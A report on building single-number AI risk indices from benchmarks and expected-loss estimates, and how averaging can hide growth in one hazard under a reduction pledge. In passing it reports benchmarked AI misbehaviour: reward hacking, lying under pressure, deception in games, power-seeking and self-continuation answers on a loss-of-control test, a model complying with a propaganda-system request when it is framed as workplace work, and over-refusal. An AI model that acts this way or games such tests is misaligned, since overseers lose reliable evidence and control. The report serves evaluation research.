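# Single-Number Measures of AI Risk: Building Them, Checking What They Hide, and Using Them as Reduction Targets

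## What a single measure of AI risk is and why people want one

A single measure of AI risk is one number that sums up how much danger artificial intelligence poses across several kinds of harm. It may describe one AI model, all of a company's models, or the company's conduct. Research groups and campaigning organisations now publish several such numbers. Once a number is published, a company or government can promise to reduce it by a stated amount before a stated date.

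The value of such a promise depends on what goes into the number. MIT's AI risk database holds more than 1,700 risks from 65 frameworks. Nobody can track that many, so people who build a summary figure first sort the risks into a few hazard categories, or types of harm AI can cause. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a rulebook that accompanies the EU's AI Act, has four. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) describes them for lay readers. The weapons category covers AI that makes chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons easier to get or more destructive to use. Cyber attack covers AI that lets people mount large or sophisticated attacks they could not mount before. Loss of control means that humans can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down a model. Harmful manipulation means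 changing what whole populations, or people who make high-stakes decisions, believe or do without their noticing.

### Hazard, harm, risk and index

Hazard, harm and risk are close to synonyms in ordinary speech, but this report uses them differently. A harm is the damage itself, such as deaths, injuries or a hospital network out of action. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a hazard as any event or activity that could cause harm, and risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. An AI model that can spot a novice's mistakes in growing a virus is therefore a hazard. The size of the risk depends on facts such as how many people would try to grow the virus, whether the model refuses to help them, and how many people the virus would kill.

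Other definitions of risk are in use. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, found three definitions in the leading risk management standards and chose the simplest for their own work, the possibility that an undesired event will occur. Under that definition, a single measure of risk only needs to give a probability. If risk also includes severity, whoever builds the measure has to decide whether a one-in-a-thousand chance of a million deaths should score the same as the certainty of a thousand deaths, since the expected number of deaths is the same.

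Evaluators can't measure this kind of risk directly, so they rely on indicators. An indicator is a measured quantity that serves as evidence about a hazard category, such as the share of harmful requests a model refuses or its score on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. A result that would usually count as good can indicate greater hazard. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) argues that GPT-5 may count as worse than GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, because GPT-5 is far more knowledgeable and could help someone design a weapon, while GPT-2 could not.

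An aggregate index, or total, is one number computed from the indicators of several hazard categories. Statisticians call it a composite indicator and have long used such figures to compare countries. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) collects much of that experience. The OECD's definition requires an underlying model, which here means a worked-out idea of what the number measures and how its parts fit together.

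The aggregation rule is the formula that turns category scores into the total, and a category's weight is how much a one-point change in its score moves the total. In a plain average of four categories, each weight is a quarter, so a ten-point rise in one category raises the total by two and a half points, and a ten-point fall in another cancels that rise. This is called offsetting, and averaging produces it whatever the categories are.

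### Three different things that share a name

The word "index" covers three kinds of figure in this field. Some are scores from tests of how AI models respond to questions and tasks, such as the Systemic Risk Index that Emmerson and colleagues built for the organisation EuroSafeAI. Others are grades of how responsibly developers behave. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on evidence that ranged from bug bounties to whistleblower protection. The third kind, estimates of probability and loss, are meant to measure the risk itself. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues describe a method in which assessors judge how likely and how severe each harm is, and a software tool gathers their judgements into a report card.

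These figures can disagree about the same company without either being wrong. The test scores from EuroSafeAI and the practice grades from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, cover the same nine developers and came out within about two months of each other. xAI came third on the tests, with 59.6 out of 100, but seventh on practice, with an F. A model can refuse most harmful requests in a test even if its developer has no working procedure for when a model does something dangerous, and the reverse can also happen.

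The three kinds also differ in what their units mean. An estimate of probability and loss can be expressed in deaths or dollars per year. A test score of 40 out of 100 does not mean a 40 percent chance of anything, and a model that scores 40 is not necessarily twice as dangerous as one that scores 20. If a pledge to "halve AI risk" refers to a test score, halving the score would fulfill it even if the danger fell by less.

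### Why people want one figure

The most obvious reason to want a single measure of AI risk is that it lets anyone compare one year with the next, provided its builder keeps the scale and components the same. The Future of Life Institute keeps its indicators largely stable between editions so that readers can follow each company's record.

A single figure also reaches people who would never read a technical report. For the July 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index, experts graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence under 37 indicators for each company. eWeek condensed the results into one headline, *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). Its staff added in the article that the scores do not certify how safely individual models perform in production, but that caution spreads less easily than the grade.

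Emmerson and colleagues let 21 lay readers explore their dashboard and then asked what they had understood about the score. Twenty were confident that they knew which direction was good, but only ten were confident that they knew what the score does not represent. The result is only suggestive, because this was a tiny convenience sample and the participants rated their own understanding. It does fit the longer experience of the OECD, which considers composite indexes much easier to interpret than a string of separate indicators but reports that users often misread them because they cannot see how the builder made them.

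For governance, the main appeal of a single number is that a promise can specify one. AI companies' promises so far are hard to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed the documents in which twelve developers explain how they will manage severe risks, and found commitments so vague that an outsider could not always tell whether the company had kept them. In 2026, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had each weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models came near certain danger thresholds. It urged Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones, and asked the other three for measurable thresholds.

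A promise such as "our total will be 20 percent lower in December 2028 than in December 2026" is appealing because it is definite. It is a reduction commitment, a promise to lower a stated measure of risk by a stated amount and date. The December 2026 scores are its baseline, the starting point for measuring the reduction. In verification, another party checks from evidence whether the company kept its word, and a stated number gives them something specific to check. The company can still abandon its pledge, but it would be hard to disguise having done so.

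### A total can fall while one hazard grows

The OECD's handbook lists arguments for and against composite figures. One argument against them, that a composite "may disguise serious failings in some dimensions", applies directly to AI. Statisticians have disagreed about composites for decades. Those the handbook calls aggregators believe that a single figure can capture something real and that it attracts the attention of the press and policymakers. Non-aggregators would stop at a good set of separate indicators, mainly because they consider any choice of weights arbitrary. The OECD does not try to settle the dispute.

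The dispute matters more for AI than for the subjects statisticians first argued about. The handbook's worked example is an index of countries' technological achievement, which covers measures such as patents, telephones and years of schooling. A country with many patents and few telephones is unevenly developed, but the imbalance isn't deadly. With AI hazards, a drop in successful cyber attacks does nothing for the people a new pathogen would kill.

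In practice, the risks from different hazards change by different amounts. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reports results for the third quarter of 2025 from Concordia AI, which runs a monitoring platform in China and keeps a separate risk figure for each of four hazards. Over one year, the highest figure that any model had reached rose by 17 percent for chemical risks and by 50 percent for loss of control. The figures for xAI's Grok models rose sharply for loss of control, while those for the Chinese developer DeepSeek's models spiked and then fell for cyber, biological and chemical risks.

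Gains in some areas have also offset losses in others in a published total. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), released in December, Anthropic scored 2.67 on a scale where an A is worth 4. Seven months later it scored 2.66, although its grade for assessing risks had dropped from B to C+, its grade for information sharing had dropped from A- to B+, and its grades in the other four areas had risen. Meta's total rose from 1.10 to 1.32 while its grade for current harms fell from D+ to D-. These grades cover company practices, so the example is only loosely analogous to a total that hides growth in one hazard. The scores are also not fully comparable because the institute changed its panel and added two indicators, both under current harms, between the two assessments.

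An invented example shows the problem without those complications. An evaluator scores each of the four hazard categories from 0 to 100, where a higher score means more danger, and uses the plain average as the total.

| Hazard category | Year one | Year two |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons (chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear) | 20 | 50 |
| Cyber attack | 60 | 20 |
| Loss of control | 40 | 40 |
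| Manipulation | 40 | 30 |
| **Total (average)** | **40** | **35** |

The total fell by an eighth over the year, while the weapons score rose to two and a half times its earlier level. A company that had promised to cut its total by a tenth could truthfully announce that it had exceeded its target.

A high number in the table is bad, but this is not true of every published index, and readers have to check each one because the direction is not clear from the name. On EuroSafeAI's Systemic Risk Index, a high score is good. Anthropic has the best score of the nine companies, 73.5, and Mistral, a French developer, has the worst, 17.9. On the Risk Index in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, lower is safer, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 ranked as the safest model at the time with 33.6. Concordia AI also calls its measure a Risk Index, and a high value again means more risk.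 The Future of Life Institute uses letter grades, with A as the best.

Whether a high score means danger or safety matters when wording a promise as well as when reading a table. On a scale where high means danger, going from 40 to 35 is a 12.5 percent reduction. Subtracting each score from 100, so that high means safety, turns the same change into a rise from 60 to 65, an improvement of a little over 8 percent. A promise of a "10 percent improvement" would be met on the first scale but not on the second.

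## Building an index from tests of AI models

Anyone building an index from tests of AI models has to decide what to score, which hazard categories to include, which tests represent each category, how to put the results on one scale, whether to count a model's general ability, and how to combine everything into a total. Any of these decisions can change which model ranks as safest, and readers can tell little about them from the final number.

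EuroSafeAI's Systemic Risk Index, from September 2026, is a good example because Emmerson and colleagues published results for each test as well as the total. They ran 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks on 18 models from nine developers. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, with a rule for marking the answers.

### Choosing what to score

The same model can be more or less dangerous depending on how people get access to it. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can use filters to block dangerous requests, but if it publishes the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), anyone can download them and run the model without filters.

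Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) launched a Safety Index on 1 December. To imitate a motivated wrongdoer, the company tried sending requests to closed models through the developers' own services and running open-weight models locally without safety classifiers. This makes open models look worse, and their developers dislike such comparisons. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Mistral complained that the Future of Life Institute's company grades penalise open-source efforts, arguing that businesses can build whatever safety controls they need into an open model. That is a fair point about a bank that runs a Mistral model for its own staff, but someone who wants to misuse the model can leave the controls out.

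The industry consortium MLCommons grades different set-ups of a model separately in AILuminate, its *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*. The benchmark's list includes Ministral 8B, a small Mistral model, once with output moderation and once without.

EuroSafeAI's dashboard can show scores for companies as well as for single models. The company scores cover three models for OpenAI but only one for Alibaba, and each is close to the average of that company's model scores. A company could therefore probably improve its score by releasing a cautious small model while still selling its most dangerous model unchanged.

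The Future of Life Institute grades companies mostly on their conduct, and model tests play only a small part. Its staff collect evidence on each company, and seven experts grade the areas that match their expertise. The indicators within an area have no fixed weights, so one expert may give most weight to outside testing and another to bug bounties. The institute averages the experts' grades for each area and then averages the six areas, counting an A+ as 4.3 points and an F as 0. Four of the nine indicators under current harms are sets of benchmarks, and one of those four is the Center for AI Safety's Risk Index. Some indicators are only distantly related to any hazard. For example, one of the ten under information sharing records whether the company answered the institute's own survey, which five of the nine companies did.

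AI systems other than chatbots also matter. Researchers at RAND, a policy research organisation, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience built a Global Risk Index for AI tools used in biology, such as programs that design proteins or predict how viruses will mutate. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* lists 13 of 57 tools as red, meaning high concern, and 15 as amber, meaning that someone should follow up case by case. Several of the red tools can do things like predict which mutations might help a pandemic pathogen escape immunity. EuroSafeAI's 18 models are all general-purpose language models, so a new tool of this kind would not change its weapons score.

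A list of tools also goes out of date. RAND considers existing assessments mostly static and is building an observatory that will search the web for new tools, screen them partly automatically, and pass the worrying ones to experts. It also plans a calculator that lets developers estimate the risk of their own tools, though it says the result won't be a safety certificate.

### Listing the hazard categories

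EuroSafeAI took its four categories from the EU's Code of Practice. Its previous ranking, *Research Output*, last updated in the first quarter of 2026, instead ranked 17 models on respect for human rights, endorsement of democracy, historical accuracy and avoidance of socially harmful actions. None of those criteria covers weapons, cyber attack or loss of control. The top five models all scored 100 on one criterion, so it did not distinguish between them. Both rankings refer to the EU's AI Act and came out within a year of each other, but a company that did well on the first had shown very little about the hazards in the second.

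Other tests cover different hazards. AILuminate covers twelve, including weapons of mass destruction, suicide, defamation and breaches of intellectual property, but has no category for loss of control. Artificial Analysis left out manipulation, bias and ideological preference because the right response is a matter of judgement, and data privacy because it depends heavily on context. It kept to harms that almost everyone condemns and plans to add the others later. This is a sensible way to start a test of refusals, because nearly everyone agrees that a model shouldn't help with a chemical weapon, while people would disagree about which political messages count as manipulative.

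An untested hazard does not count toward the index. In the invented example from the first section, where higher scores mean more danger, the weapons score rose from 20 to 50 while the average of all four categories fell from 40 to 35. If the evaluator had never tested for weapons, the average of the other three would have fallen from 46.7 to 30. The company could then have announced a cut of more than a third, and its figures would not have shown that the weapons danger had grown.

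Readers are not good at noticing such gaps. In a user study by Emmerson and colleagues, fewer than half of the 21 participants said they knew what the score leaves out. Only 12 said they could tell a missing measurement from a poor result, and the same number found it clear that one total isn't enough to call an organisation safe.

### Matching tests to categories

A legal category such as "loss of control" is very broad, while a benchmark usually measures one narrow behaviour. To connect the two, Emmerson and colleagues used MIT's database of AI risks to match each benchmark to particular harms and each harm to one of the four categories. They then kept the benchmarks they judged to give the clearest evidence and removed items that were too similar to each other. They accept that reasonable experts might choose differently.

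The score for each category is the plain average of its tests, and the total is the plain average of the four categories. Anthropic's category scores of 85.7, 73.3, 75.4 and 59.8, for example, give its total of 73.5. The dashboard also displays a few tests that its builders call diagnostic, which do not count towards the grade. The number of graded tests differs a lot between categories, so a test has more weight in the total if its category has fewer of them.

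| Category | Tests that count | Share of the total for each test |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 2 | 12.5% |
| Cyber attack | 3 | 8.3% |
| Loss of control | 1 | 25% |
| Harmful manipulation | 11 | 2.3% |

Because the total is a plain average of the four categories, the single loss-of-control test counts as much as all eleven manipulation tests combined. That test is multiple-choice, and some of the answers show a wish to gain power or resources, to keep running, or to side with other AIs against human operators. A model could do well by picking the answers that sound safe, whatever it would do with real access to a company's computers. If a developer trained its model to answer these questions better and raised its score on the test by 20 points, its total would rise by 5 points.

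The manipulation category has the opposite problem. It has eleven tests, but six of them mainly concern the model's political values. One of the six compares how warmly a model rates democratic and autocratic leaders, and another uses the F-scale, a mid-century questionnaire about authoritarian personality. Authoritarian leanings in a widely used model would be worrying, but they are different from an ability to shift the beliefs of a whole population without people noticing. In one of the more relevant tests, evaluators cast the model as a persuader with an unethical goal and record whether it accepts the job.

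This shortage of suitable tests goes beyond EuroSafeAI. Emmerson and colleagues cite *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi and colleagues, 2025), which mapped existing benchmark questions onto the EU's Code and found substantial gaps in their coverage. An index builder who insists on four well-measured categories may not have the tests for them.

The Center for AI Safety does without categories in its Risk Index and averages six tests directly. The Future of Life Institute collected the results on 15 May 2026 for its own report. Lower scores are safer, and these are the results for four of the models:

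| Test | What it measures | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Red Teaming | Giving in to attacks and planted instructions | 44.5 | 41.5 | 68.0 | 90.1 |
| Virology refusal | Answering hazardous virology questions | 42.3 | 84.0 | 99.5 | 43.9 |
| Exam miscalibration | Misjudging its own accuracy on expert exam questions | 28.1 | 41.9 | 50.3 | 42.5 |
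| MASK | Lying under pressure | 17.1 | 9.9 | 53.8 | 48.3 |
| Machiavelli | Deception in text-based games | 56.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 | 53.7 |
| TextQuests Harm | Wanton harm in adventure games | 20.8 | 24.4 | 18.8 | 3.9 |
| **Average** | | **34.8** | **42.3** | **57.7** | **47.1** |

Because the index is a plain average, overconfidence on exam questions counts as much as helping with dangerous virology. GPT-5.5 scored twice as badly as Claude Opus 4.7 on virology. OpenAI could cut GPT-5.5's total by 2.3 points either by lowering its virology score from 84.0 to 70.2 or by improving its exam calibration to Claude's level and leaving the virology answers alone. People worried about pandemics would be unlikely to consider these two improvements equivalent.

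The scores also suggest that newer models don't necessarily do better. Claude Opus 4.5 led the ranking in late 2025 with 33.6, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 34.8 about half a year later. The 1.2-point difference could easily be noise, but it isn't an improvement. Developers have released newer models since May.

### Putting the results on one scale

Test results come in different units, such as the percentage of requests refused, a rating from one to five, or the distance between two answers. EuroSafeAI converts each result to a score from 0 to 100, where higher is safer, and then to one of fifteen grades from F- to A+. Some results have to be reversed first. For example, a model with more right answers on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to weapons, is more dangerous.

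Tests scored on the same scale can still affect an index unequally, because companies' scores vary more on some tests than on others. Among the manipulation tests, Role Model Bias examines whom a model names as role models for a nationality, and the nine companies' scores run only from 67.2 to 78.8. Human Rights Persona Gap gives a model the same scenarios twice, telling it once to defend individual liberty and once to defend state authority, and counts a wide gap between its answers as failure. Scores on that test run from 0.2 to 75.4. Both tests have a weight of one eleventh within the category, but the second has more than six times the spread, so it has much more effect on how the companies rank.

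Statisticians often put tests with different score ranges on a common scale through min-max normalisation, which gives the best model 0, the worst 100, and the others scores in between. The drawback is that a model's score then depends on which other models are in the comparison. On the Machiavelli test in the Center for AI Safety's index, the best of the eight models scored 52.0 and the worst, from Mistral, scored 66.1. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 55.7, which would become 26 after normalisation. If Mistral's model were removed, the worst remaining score would be 60.1, and Gemini's normalised score would rise to 46, making it look more dangerous even though its test result had not changed.

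AILuminate has a similar weakness. MLCommons runs a set of prompts, uses evaluator models to identify responses that break its standard, and compares the share of bad responses with that of a reference model. The reference combines the two best-performing open-weight systems with fewer than 15 billion parameters. A system is graded "Poor" if its share of bad responses is more than three times the reference's, "Fair" if it is between one and a half and three times, "Good" if it is between half and one and a half times, and "Very Good" if it is below half. Only the top grade, "Excellent", has a fixed requirement, which is less than 0.1 percent bad responses.

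Suppose that 4 percent of the reference's responses are bad, compared with 3 percent of the responses from a company's chatbot, so the chatbot gets a "Good". If small open models then improve and MLCommons updates the reference to 1.5 percent, the same chatbot has twice the reference's rate of bad responses and drops to "Fair", though nothing about it has changed. If the reference got worse instead, a company could keep its grade while its product got worse. Relative grades make sense for a buyer choosing between chatbots today, but they are a poor basis for a promise about how much safer a product will be in two years.

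MLCommons acknowledges that AILuminate has other limits. It uses single artificial prompts in English and assumes a user with at most moderate knowledge, so a good grade is not evidence of how the chatbot would respond to a trained biologist who asked repeatedly over a week.

### Deciding whether capability counts

Most of the tests so far measure a model's willingness to help with harmful requests. The damage also depends on how useful that help would be. An index builder can ignore this, test for dangerous knowledge separately, or include the model's general ability in the score.

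By default, EuroSafeAI treats WMDP, a test of weapons knowledge, as a diagnostic test and leaves it out of the score. Anthropic's weapons score of 85.7 is the average of two tests of willingness. Its models know a great deal about weapons, so their reversed WMDP score is only 8.1. Counting WMDP as a third test would lower the weapons score to 59.8 and the total from 73.5 to about 67. Mistral's weapons score would barely change, from 9.4 to 9.0, because it was already low.

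The dashboard has a slider for people who think capability should count. The formula behind it is

score(w) = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w

where s is the safety score, c is a measure of the model's general capability and w, between 0 and 1, is the weight that the user gives to capability. This is a weighted geometric mean, which multiplies the two quantities where an ordinary average would add them. At w = 0 only safety behaviour matters, and at w = 1 only capability does.

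Suppose a strong model has a safety score of 90 and a capability score of 60, and a weak one has a safety score of 60 and a capability score of 20. With the slider w at zero, the strong model leads by 90 to 60. With w at one half, the formula takes the square root of the safety score multiplied by (100 − capability). The strong model gets √(90 × 40) = 60 and the weak one √(60 × 80) ≈ 69, so the weak model ranks as safer. The order changes when w passes about 0.37, and the test results don't determine whether w should be above or below that point.

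There is a good case for raising w, the weight on general capability, somewhat. A highly capable model that helps with one harmful request in ten could do far more damage than a weak one that helps with half of them. But general capability tends to rise with each generation of models, so a company that had promised to improve a score with a high w would see its score get worse even if its safeguards improved modestly. Some people would welcome such a target, but anyone who adopts it should understand that meeting it requires either much better safeguards or holding back capability.

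The measure of capability is also crude. EuroSafeAI takes c from the Intelligence Index, which consists of tests of knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. None of these tests focuses on weapons or persuasion, and EuroSafeAI uses the same c for all four hazard categories. Concordia AI's platform, by contrast, has separate capability and safety scores for each domain.

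Worse, c can change when the model doesn't. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model & API Providers Analysis* lists version 4.2 of the Intelligence Index on 4 September and version 4.3, which EuroSafeAI used, on 7 September. The newer version replaced one test and upgraded another. If harder tests lowered the strong model's capability score from 60 to 50, its combined score at w = 0.5 would rise from 60 to 67, and it would look safer only because Artificial Analysis had changed its tests.

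An index can also end up measuring general ability, because some tests labeled as safety tests mostly measure how capable a model is. Scores on these tests improve with every larger model, and critics call it "safetywashing" when people mistake such gains for progress on safety. The Future of Life Institute values the Center for AI Safety's six tests partly because their results have a low correlation with general capability. Anyone building an index can check a test the same way, by comparing models' scores on it with their scores on general benchmarks. If the two are almost perfectly correlated, the test adds hardly any information about safety. A low correlation doesn't by itself make a test worth including, because the test may measure a minor risk. Overconfidence on exam questions, for example, may be quite separate from general ability but matter much less than help with making a virus.

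### Keeping leaked test items out of the score

Developers train models on text from the internet, where public benchmarks are also posted. A model may have learned a test item along with the response evaluators want, a problem researchers call contamination. If so, a good score proves little about how the model handles new requests.

Old tests can also stop distinguishing between good models. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* marks the HarmBench benchmark as saturated, and EuroSafeAI's results fit this label. HarmBench is one of two tests behind EuroSafeAI's weapons score and uses direct requests for help with chemical or biological harm. Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai and Google all score between 94 and 98 on it. The same five score between 24.6 and 77.0 on the other test, SOSBench, where evaluators check whether an answer would make the requester more capable than general knowledge would.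 Google's weapons score of 60.9 is the average of 97.2 on HarmBench and 24.6 on SOSBench.

One remedy is to keep some prompts secret. Scale Labs uses both public and private prompts for its FORTRESS leaderboard, which covers risks to national security and public safety. Secrecy protects the test, but outsiders then have to trust the organisation that holds the private prompts.

Emmerson and colleagues instead rewrite public items, in three stages:

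1. They run each item as published. They keep the result for comparison, but it doesn't count towards the score, because the model may have memorised the item.
2. They vary the item in four ways. They reword it, switch it between formal and casual language, change the framing (for instance to "How would one do this?"), or follow the model's answer by asking whether it is sure.
3. They bury the request in a realistic working situation. Another AI model, Hermes 4 70B, which they chose partly because it rarely refuses, writes instructions for an AI assistant, background documents and a message from a user who needs the thing done.

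The third stage can make a big difference. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick refused a direct request to create an AI that spreads propaganda against feminist movements. When it was given the role of assistant at a geopolitical consulting firm and received the same request with a confidential meeting transcript and an internal analysis attached, it started laying out a system architecture.

The variations in the second stage had little effect on the scores of the 18 models. The largest fall from the published items was 3.1 points, for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and four models did slightly better. Either few models had memorised these items or the changes were too mild to reveal memorisation. The realistic situations had much larger effects, in both directions. DeepSeek V4 Pro fell from 72.1 on the published items to 51.5, while Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 87.0 to 93.2. A score based only on short, blunt questions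 would have shown a much smaller gap between these two models.

Rewriting a request may change what it asks for. A human judge compared 96 rewritten items with the originals and found that 83 percent kept the original harm, but only two thirds of the manipulation items did. Some of the movement in manipulation scores may therefore come from changed questions. The figures for single categories are rough estimates, since each rests on 24 pairs.

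Two AI models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, marked the responses wherever the benchmark had no fixed answer. They agreed with human markers about as well as the humans agreed with each other, with Cohen's kappas of 0.79 and 0.78, compared with 0.82 between humans (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). The human check covered only five items on loss of control, the category where one test determines a quarter of the total. Claude also refused to mark 12 of the sampled responses.

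### Combining the results

When an index tests several versions of each item, its builder has to decide how to score a model that behaves well on most versions and badly on one. EuroSafeAI offers an average view, which takes the mean of the results from the second and third stages, and a worst-case view, which averages the lowest score for each item. If a model refuses a request in all four variations but complies in the realistic situation, the item scores 50 in the average view and 0 in the worst-case view.

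Every model scores lower in the worst-case view, by between 14.8 and 36.6 points, and models with similar averages can have very different worst-case scores. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash averages 73.7 and Meta's much smaller Llama 3.1 8B averages 72.4, but in the worst case Gemini scores 53.3 and Llama 35.8. Llama is apparently much easier to persuade, and an attacker needs only one version of a request to work.

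The published company totals, such as Anthropic's 73.5, are within about a point of the averages of their models' worst-case scores. In the average view, Anthropic's two models score 87.9 and 89.9. Comparing this year's figure in one view with next year's in the other could therefore show a change of 15 points even if the scores in each view had stayed the same.

A worst-case score also depends on how many versions of each item the evaluators try. Suppose a model fails one version in ten, at random. Its average score will be 90 however many versions there are. With five versions per item, it passes all of them 59 percent of the time, so its worst-case score is 59. With ten versions, the score drops to 35. Evaluators who add rewordings from one year to the next will make models look worse.

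The name "worst case" is easy to misunderstand because the view uses the worst version of each item but still averages the items, the tests and the four hazard categories. If it used only the worst hazard category, Anthropic's total would be 59.8, its manipulation score. A company that became much more dangerous on weapons but safer on everything else could still improve its total in both the worst-case and average views. Only 14 of the 21 people in the user study said they understood how the choice between the two views can change a company's ranking.

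Builders also have to decide what to do about models that refuse too much. EuroSafeAI reports how often models refuse legitimate security questions but leaves this out of the grade because, its builders argue, false refusals don't reflect the risk. They point out that a model that refused to write any code would look perfectly safe on cyber attack. Artificial Analysis avoids this problem by testing harmful and harmless requests of the same type. Its score is a weighted mean of the share of harmful requests a model refuses and the share of harmless ones it answers, with more weight on the refusals.

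The relative weights of risk and over-refusal can decide which model ranks first. *FORTRESS* (2025) reports a separate score for each, and lower is better on both. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a risk score of 14.1 and an over-refusal score of 21.8, while OpenAI's o1 had 21.7 and 5.2. With equal weights, o1 has the better average, 13.4 to 17.9. If risk counts three times as much as over-refusal, Claude does, 16.0 to 17.6. Both models are old now, but the same can happen with any pair in which one model has the better risk score and the other the better over-refusal score.

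An index also needs a rule for missing results. When the Future of Life Institute collected the Center for AI Safety's scores, Alibaba's Qwen3.6 Max had no result for Agent Red Teaming. Its average of 56.3 covers only the other five tests, which is equivalent to assuming it would have scored 56.3 on the sixth. Mistral's and DeepSeek's models both scored about 91 on that test. A similar result would have raised Qwen's average to 62 and placed it behind DeepSeek instead of ahead.

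A missing result can even look like a real one. Among the scores that the institute took from Stanford's HELM Safety benchmark, Gemini 3.1 Pro has 0.00 on one of the five tests, which measures social bias, but an average of 0.87. The other four results average 0.87, and including the zero would lower that to 0.70, so whoever calculated the average seems to have treated the zero as a failed measurement. That was probably the right decision, but someone who checked only the averages would not know about it.

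A builder can also report test results separately instead of combining them. The AI safety startup Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker in December 2026 with 17 benchmarks and results for individual tests. One test measured reward hacking, where a model exploits loopholes to score well without doing the task. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8 percent of the time and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8 percent. Two other Google models did best on prompt injection, where attackers hide instructions in the material an AI processes. The 17 benchmarks also include excessive token use, which is mostly a matter of cost, and a plain average would give it the same weight as manipulating users.

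## Building an index from estimates of probability and loss

Test scores have no natural unit, so they can't show whether a fall in one hazard makes up for a rise in another. The alternative is to estimate how likely each hazard is to cause a harmful event in a given year and how much damage that event would do, then add up the results in deaths or dollars per year.

### Expected loss and combined probability

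Expected loss is the average yearly loss that the estimates imply. For n hazards, the formula is

expected loss = p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + … + pₙLₙ

where p is the chance that a hazard leads to a harmful event in a year and L is the loss if it does. A hazard with a 1 in 50 chance of killing 1,000 people adds 20 deaths a year to the total.

Some people care more about whether any disaster happens at all. The chance of at least one event in a year is

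combined probability = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Each bracket is the chance that one hazard causes no event, so the product is the chance of a year with no events. For four hazards with a 10 percent chance each, the combined probability of at least one event is 34 percent.

This second formula is right only if the hazards are independent. Suppose a single cause, such as the theft of one powerful model, would set off all four events together. The chance of at least one event would then be 10 percent. If the events could never happen in the same year, it would be 40 percent. Without knowing how the hazards are linked, one can say only that the chance lies between the largest single probability and the sum of them all.

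Expected loss depends less on how the hazards are linked. In all three cases above, the average is 0.4 events per year, so if each event kills 1,000 people, the expected loss is 400 deaths a year. Adding up the hazards' expected losses gives the wrong total when one event changes the damage that another does. Suppose a pandemic has a 1 in 100 yearly chance and would kill 100,000 people, and a cyber attack on hospitals has the same chance and would kill 1,000. The formula gives 1,010 deaths a year. If the same attackers always caused both at once, and the loss of the hospitals doubled the pandemic's toll, the true figure would be 2,010. If the two events were independent, they would coincide on average once in 10,000 years, and the formula would be only 10 deaths a year too low.

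For this reason, engineers in other fields handle dependent risks differently from independent ones. Barker, Groom and Hogan (2025), in *A Risk Aggregation Approach to Support Risk Assessment*, propose different methods for ships depending on whether the risks are dependent and, if not, whether they are of the same type.

### What the sum hides

Suppose hazard A is a type of cyber attack with a 1 in 10 chance each year of killing 100 people, and hazard B is an engineered pathogen with a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of killing a million. Each has an expected toll of 10 deaths a year. Better security then halves the chance of A, while more helpful AI models raise the chance of B by 40 percent.

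| Hazard | Chance before | Expected deaths before | Chance after | Expected deaths after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (100 deaths) | 1 in 10 | 10 | 1 in 20 | 5 |
| B (1,000,000 deaths) | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 1.4 in 100,000 | 14 |
| **Total** | | **20** | | **19** |

A company that had promised to cut expected deaths by 5 percent would have kept its promise, even though disaster B, with a million deaths, had become 40 percent more likely. The combined probability is even less sensitive to B. It falls from about 10 percent to about 5 percent, and B would have to become more than 5,000 times as likely to cancel that fall.

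Someone who cares only about the average number of deaths should accept the trade, since it saves one life a year. One reason to reject it is that a disaster that kills a million people might also bring down governments or cripple health systems, which an estimate of its immediate deaths would miss. Either way, people can't see from the total that there is a trade to consider.

A frequency-severity curve does. For each number of deaths N, it gives how often events that kill at least N people happen. These are the values for the example:

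| Events that kill at least | Per 100,000 years, before | Per 100,000 years, after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 person | 10,001 | 5,001.4 |
| 100 people | 10,001 | 5,001.4 |
| 1,000 people | 1 | 1.4 |
| 1,000,000 people | 1 | 1.4 |

The new curve runs below the old one up to 100 deaths and above it beyond that. The expected loss is the area under the curve, so very different curves can have the same expected loss. Before the change, the area is 100 × 10,001 plus 999,900 × 1, or two million deaths per 100,000 years, which is 20 a year.

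The curve also doesn't show what caused the events, because it sorts them only by size. If a weapons disaster became more likely and a loss-of-control disaster of the same size became less likely by the same amount, the curve wouldn't change. Showing such a shift requires a separate curve for each hazard category.

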